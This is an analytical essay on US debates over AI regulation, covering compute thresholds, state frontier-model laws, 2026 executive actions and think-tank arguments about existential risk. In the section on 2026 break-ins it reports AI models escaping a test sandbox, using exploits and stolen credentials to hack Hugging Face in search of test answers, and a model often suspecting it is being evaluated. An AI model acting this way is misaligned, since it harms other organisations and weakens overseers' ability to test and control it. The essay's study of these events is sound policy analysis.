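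Anthropic's Mythos model tested the argument in April 2026. The company announced that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it gave access only to selected partners, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts. The danger was therefore visible before criminals had used the model, contrary to what the NTIA comment would suggest. But Anthropic held the model back though no law required it to, which is the kind of responsible conduct Chilson and Whitehair expected from companies with reputations to protect. The case supports examining models before release more clearly than it supports requiring this by law.

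Their comment also argued that model weights deserve the First Amendment protection that a federal trial court gave the source code of encryption software in *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1996). Chilson and Whitehair reasoned that weights, like source code, communicate information to a computer, much as a roll of punched paper does to a player piano. They also argued that courts should apply the strictest scrutiny to a rule forcing developers to make models answer in ways the government prefers.

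That last claim is the strongest, because such a rule would regulate what a model may say. The broader claim is uncertain. An appeals court agreed with the *Bernstein* ruling in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion, so the case left no binding precedent. *Bernstein* also concerned code that a programmer had written and other people could read, while weights are billions of numbers produced by training. In any event, section 4.2 did not stop anyone from publishing a model.

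In its July 2024 report, the NTIA recommended no restrictions on open weights for the time being, which was the result the Abundance Institute wanted. But the agency also advised the government to collect evidence on the risks of these models and be ready to act if the evidence changed, so it had not accepted the argument that models were the wrong thing to monitor.

### The number itself

The think tanks said little about the choice of 10^26 as the threshold. One of the principles Thierer attached to his testimony was that lawmakers should regulate the outputs of AI systems, not their inputs. Computing power is an input, so this principle would rule out any compute threshold, however well chosen. Chilson commented on the arithmetic in a footnote, where he pointed out that the order's definition of a floating-point operation was closer to Wikipedia's than to the engineering standard. The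 slip hardly mattered, because the threshold also counted integer operations.

The detailed criticism came from outside this group, from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab Cohere For AI. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between computing power and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small models were outperforming much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data and post-training techniques could also make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute. She expected a fixed threshold to become outdated, and suggested thresholds that adjust as the field changes and a risk index that combines several measures.

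Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it tends to rise with capability. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies and most academics. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take.

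Hooker was right about the speed of change. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported results competitive with leading American models such as GPT-4o. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the order's threshold. But section 4.2 used compute mostly as Heim and Koessler recommended, to decide who had to report, and it required Commerce to update the conditions regularly. Missing some models was therefore a smaller failure than it would have been if the threshold were a safety standard.

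By July 2026, Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, was making a version of Hooker's point. He told AEI's Shane Tews that FLOP might once have been a good proxy for a model's risks, but that this was harder to defend now that capable open-source models were not far behind the frontier (Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*).

### What became of the order and its threshold

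President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

By then, State Senator Scott Wiener had already used the threshold in a California bill, SB 1047, which applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have gone well beyond reporting by requiring developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

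Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons that overlapped with those of both sets of critics. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. But he also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, which was nearly the opposite of the think tanks' view.

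A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which again defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval to release a model. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York has also passed frontier-model legislation, and the bill its legislature approved in June 2025 used the same figure. The threshold is therefore still in use after the order's end, and it again triggers disclosure requirements. Because elected legislatures passed these laws, they address the objection about executive power, but not the objection to regulating models.

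### The same groups in June 2026

Two decisions by the Trump administration in June 2026 provide some evidence about whether the think tanks opposed executive power over AI or only a Democratic president's use of it.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House shortened the period after technology executives objected. Officials are to identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, rather than by a compute threshold.

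Reactions mostly mixed approval with suspicion. Juan Londoño of Cato told Fortune (2026) that the order was imperfect but "a step in the right direction". Wayne Crews's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, published by CEI, praised the rejection of licensing but warned against turning cooperation into "an unofficial system of AI governance". Frazier raised the same concern in his conversation with Tews, saying that a president could publicly praise participating companies and shame the others.

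Access to an unreleased model is arguably more intrusive than a report on a company's own tests, but Biden's order used compulsion and Trump's does not. In practice, compulsion and legal authority seem to have mattered more to these groups than the principle that governments should look at uses and leave models alone. Londoño's approval of the new order is hard to reconcile with that principle, since the order selects models by their capabilities before anyone has misused them.

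The second decision came ten days later, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Reuters reported that the letter cited the danger of military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere. The immediate cause seems to have been a finding by Amazon researchers that they could get around some of Fable's safeguards.

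This time the think tanks condemned a Republican administration in language at least as strong as they had used in 2024. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed" and complained that a rival model with the same weakness faced no controls. Thierer blamed Anthropic for inviting controls on frontier models, but still called the action "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for Cato, Frazier (2026) objected that the government had announced no rule in advance, had not explained itself in public and might lack the legal power. He asked Congress to legislate and quoted, without objecting, Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe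 deployments through a fair statutory process, which is far from the position Thierer and Chilson took on licensing in 2023.

The legal dispute resembled the earlier one. Export rules deal mainly with goods and technical information that cross a border, and it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explained. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, and the same could fairly be said of section 705 and the reports Biden wanted. But the consequences were very different, since a company covered by section 4.2 had to file paperwork, while Anthropic lost all its customers for two models overnight.

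Huddleston's 2024 testimony holds up well here. She warned Congress not to assume that only people who shared its preferences would use the powers a president claimed. It is less clear that revoking Biden's order helped. Just Security pointed out that the revocation had discarded a system for collecting safety test results, the kind of information officials were scrambling to get in June 2026. That system might have given Commerce an earlier and calmer way to raise its concerns, but it would not have stopped a secretary determined to use export law.

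Commerce partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiation, according to S&P Global, and both models were available again by 2 July. By then the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded that the voluntary programme was really involuntary licensing. It also reported that OpenAI seemed to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime.

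## The argument against existential risk as a basis for policy

Two short documents from the spring of 2023 started this part of the debate. The pause letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, and the other signatories did not help draft it. The extinction statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who organised it, later said he had noticed that many academics were worried but afraid to speak up.

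The think tanks made three claims, often all at once: the danger is speculative, people with something to gain have exaggerated it, and the proposed remedies would fail or do more damage than AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the danger could be real even if the people warning about it profit from doing so, and the remedies could still be terrible.

### A speculative danger

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for R Street, Adam Thierer (2023) objected that people use "existential risk" too loosely, sometimes even for social media, and that nobody can regulate a risk without first defining the harm. He thought precautionary rules were easiest to justify for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening" to life. He was blunter in the September 2023 debate, where he complained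 of "hypothetical things pulled from the pages of sci-fi novels", according to the Brookings Institution transcript.

Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, so the dispute is about whether it is probable and tangible. Thierer accepted that killer robots were a tangible risk that might require some precautionary regulation. He treated superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a much more open-ended problem.

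Tyler Cowen, the economist who leads the Mercatus Center, reached a similar position for a different reason. In a March 2023 blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argued that nobody can foresee the results of so large a change, just as people could not foresee the effects of the printing press. He thought long arguments for doom only seem to predict what will happen. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had wrongly inferred "it will be fine" from "we cannot predict this". Deep uncertainty also weakens confident forecasts of AI's benefits.

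Hendrycks's answer at Brookings was less like science fiction than Thierer's description of it. He listed four sources of danger: deliberate misuse, accidents, competitive pressure and rogue AI systems. For the next few years, he gave misuse and competition priority over accidents and rogue systems. In his account of competition, a company that slows down for safety loses ground to one that does not, so all companies hurry. Later, businesses that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until people have only nominal control. This account doesn't involve AI systems scheming against people, but it is a forecast, and Thierer could fairly ask for evidence of each step.

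Gillian Hadfield argued that uncertainty was a reason to look more closely. Developers had disclosed basic facts about GPT-3 but not about their newest models, and university laboratories could not reproduce these systems to test them. She wanted a national register, under which nobody would be allowed to buy or sell a frontier model's services until its developer had told an agency about its size, training data, capabilities and test results. The agency could also attach conditions to registration, such as keeping the model away from certain users, which would have given the register some of the force of a licence.

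Thierer conceded more here than his rhetoric suggested. He said he was "all right with certain types of registration" and would not argue against transparency, though he worried about trade secrets and security. He also claimed that no technology in history had been studied more before its widespread release. That may be true, but Hadfield was complaining that the companies controlled what outsiders could study.

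### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found an unknown vulnerability and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents left test environments and hacked other systems.

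These incidents bear directly on loss of control. OpenAI's models pursued a goal by unauthorised means, got past the barriers around them and harmed another company, and OpenAI was not the first to notice. But the goal was narrow, Hugging Face's defences worked, and OpenAI deactivated the research system afterwards. The incidents do not show that a model could stop people from switching it off or gain lasting power, let alone kill everyone.

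Testing has also become harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use. The finding does not prove that this model does, but it makes a good test result less reassuring, which is a problem for anyone who wants regulation to wait for clear evidence of danger.

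The later steps towards extinction are still in dispute. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect rapid progress and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, there will be more time for the trial and error that Thierer favours. But they also want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

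In 2023, it was fair to call the whole path from chatbots to extinction speculative. Extinction itself is still speculative, but the escape of an AI agent from a test environment no longer is. The Hugging Face break-in alone could justify a rule about how developers contain their models, whatever one thinks about extinction.

### Who gains from alarm

The fullest version of the argument about motives came from Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They began by conceding that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics discuss them calmly. They then listed four signs of panic:

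- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated references to dystopian films, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against technology
- calls for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of research or global government
- silence about what those controls would cost

Some of the statements they cite as extreme rhetoric are hard to defend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel suggested that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. But a call for sweeping controls is a policy conclusion that someone can reach calmly. The list also includes Hendrycks's argument that competition may favour selfish AI systems. He may be wrong, but calling his argument extreme does not show that he is.

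Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe two kinds of incentive. They use "Panic-as-a-Business" for groups that believe AI will wipe out humanity and want all resources to go towards preventing it, and they associate these groups with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They use "AI Panic Marketing" for companies that advertise the power of their products by warning about them, and cite a New York Times profile of Anthropic's anxious employees, published the day the company launched its Claude 2 chatbot.

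Their main evidence for the first incentive is funding. They cite a Washington Post figure that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to fight "rogue AI". Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of Hendrycks's centre in 2022. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on Elon Musk for funding until 2021, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin gave it $665.8 million in a digital coin.

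This spending helps explain how a niche concern attracted so many researchers and advocates. It doesn't show that the concern is mistaken, because donors also fund work on dangers they sincerely believe in. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim independently, including claims from think tanks that take money from technology companies.

The evidence that panic drove policy is weaker. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report more than 90 AI bills by midsummer 2023, then nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024. The two counts come from different trackers and cover AI bills of every kind. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also say that some lawmakers were responding to "risks more mundane than 'superintelligence'", such as privacy.

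Their best polling evidence predates both the open letters and the New York Times column about Microsoft's Bing chatbot that they call a turning point. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in 2023 whether they worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and the worried share rose from 44 to 56 per cent. Monmouth published the second result on 15 February 2023, a day before the column and five weeks before the pause letter, so the open letters did not cause the increase.

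### What the signatories believed

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also use *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a small study of people who signed the pause letter, written for a course at MIT. Struckman and Kupiec contacted the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. By then the letter had more than 50,000 signatures. They acknowledged their "exceptionally small sample size" and the bias in how they had chosen it.

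Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Others signed to get the attention of regulators or the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power.

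Weiss-Blatt and colleagues conclude that the respondents' concerns "were not centered on 'human extinction' at all". This is an overstatement, since they also quote the finding that a few respondents shared the letter's existential focus. They omit the only point on which Struckman and Kupiec found complete agreement, that AI development was moving too fast. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, warned of a future "where you only have one shot at getting something right".

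The interviews are good evidence that not everyone who signed was predicting doom. They also show that support for slowing AI development extended well beyond people who feared extinction, which counts against the idea that a few wealthy donors manufactured it. But the study covers only the pause letter. The extinction statement, whose signers included Representative Ted Lieu, was a single sentence about extinction.

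The paper predicted that the panic would fade as the public got used to AI. Politics did move in that direction for a while, and by 2025 Sam Altman had stopped asking for licences. But in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Marketing is a poor explanation, because the statement came just after OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Self-interest is still a possible motive, because a slowdown that bound everyone would protect careful companies from less careful rivals.

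### Pauses, treaties and surveillance

The strongest part of Thierer's R Street study is its discussion of remedies, where he asks whether global controls on AI are practical and whether they might create even bigger existential risks.

Thierer's case against a pause starts with governments' record of resisting or violating weapons bans. Russia said it would not comply with a ban on killer robots, and the United States, Britain, Israel and Australia also opposed one. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed biological weapons on a huge scale. Governments were also spending heavily on AI, so Thierer expected them to ignore calls to limit their computing power. He argued that a country that did pause might be vulnerable to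 one that had not.

These precedents justify scepticism about promises that nobody can check. But Thierer also notes that the number of nuclear weapons in the world fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, and he partly credits international efforts. He thought AI would be harder to control because code is intangible and people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. Much AI research can be done that way, but training a frontier model can't. Lieu told the Brookings audience that ChatGPT depended on about 25,000 expensive Nvidia chips and that its power use was visible from space.

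Thierer and Hendrycks debated directly whether the United States could control AI development abroad. Thierer cited a ranking of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which put 227 in China and 118 in the United States. Hendrycks replied that the ranking presumably counted machines built on general-purpose processors, which matter little for AI. He said American companies dominated the specialised chips that do matter, and the United States had real influence over their supply. Thierer's better example was Falcon 180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates that had just overtaken Meta's Llama 2. Washington had no obvious way to restrain the Emirates as it could Meta. Hendrycks saw such foreign models as a reason to start regulating computing power while the United States still had influence over the chip supply.

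Thierer used the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explore a further problem with a global authority. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some future technology could make civilisation so easy to destroy that ordinary policing would not be enough. Society could not rely on trial and error in that case, because the first error could be fatal. The possible responses Bostrom discusses include restricting dangerous materials and, at the extreme, worldwide surveillance to catch people before they act.

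Thierer objected that no country would let an outside body watch all its scientists, and that surveillance could never cover every place where risky work might happen. He argued that rogue states would cheat, and that researchers working on beneficial technologies, including defences against catastrophe, might give up if officials were always watching them. Above all, he warned that a government with such power could become the disaster it was meant to prevent, and quoted the researcher Maxwell Tabarrok's claim that "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk."

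This is a powerful objection to universal surveillance, and Bostrom acknowledges the danger. It is weaker against inspecting a few enormous data centres, which would not require anyone to watch private citizens. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that most people worried about extinction do not go as far as Bostrom. But if training a dangerous model became cheap enough to do at home, data centre inspections would miss it, and Thierer's warning about surveillance would apply in full.

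### Continuous coordination

Thierer instead proposed constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies. He cited the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, technical standards like those that keep the internet running, and small coalitions such as the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). He also suggested an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which might "craft or even enforce voluntary best practices".

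Thierer's suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of his study. A few pages earlier, he used the IAEA's report of 2.5 tons of missing uranium in Libya to show how badly international monitoring can fail, and the IAEA relies on binding agreements and inspectors as well as conversation. He does not explain what would happen if the owner of a dangerous project carried on after everyone had discussed it. He does warn that governments without a better option might turn to sabotage, which is a good reason to try for an enforceable agreement. The United States and Israel were probably behind the Stuxnet computer virus, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme.

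*Pacing the Frontier* accepts part of Thierer's diagnosis. Its signatories say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They want an international effort to build those tools, but do not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the statement for separating preparation from action, which let people sign without agreeing on how serious the danger was. Thierer saw the lack of reliable verification as a reason to abandon the idea of a pause, but these employees want to work on solving it. Whether China would accept the result of that work is as uncertain as it was in 2023.

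Voluntary promises also have a gap, because the company that would have to stop decides whether the condition for stopping has been met. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pause development if a model reaches "critical" risk. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in may have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did.

The think tank writers have changed their views on remedies more than their views on the danger. Thierer accepted some registration three months after his R Street study. Kevin Frazier appeared open to a legal power to block unsafe models, but he was responding to the export controls of June 2026, not to a new fear of extinction.
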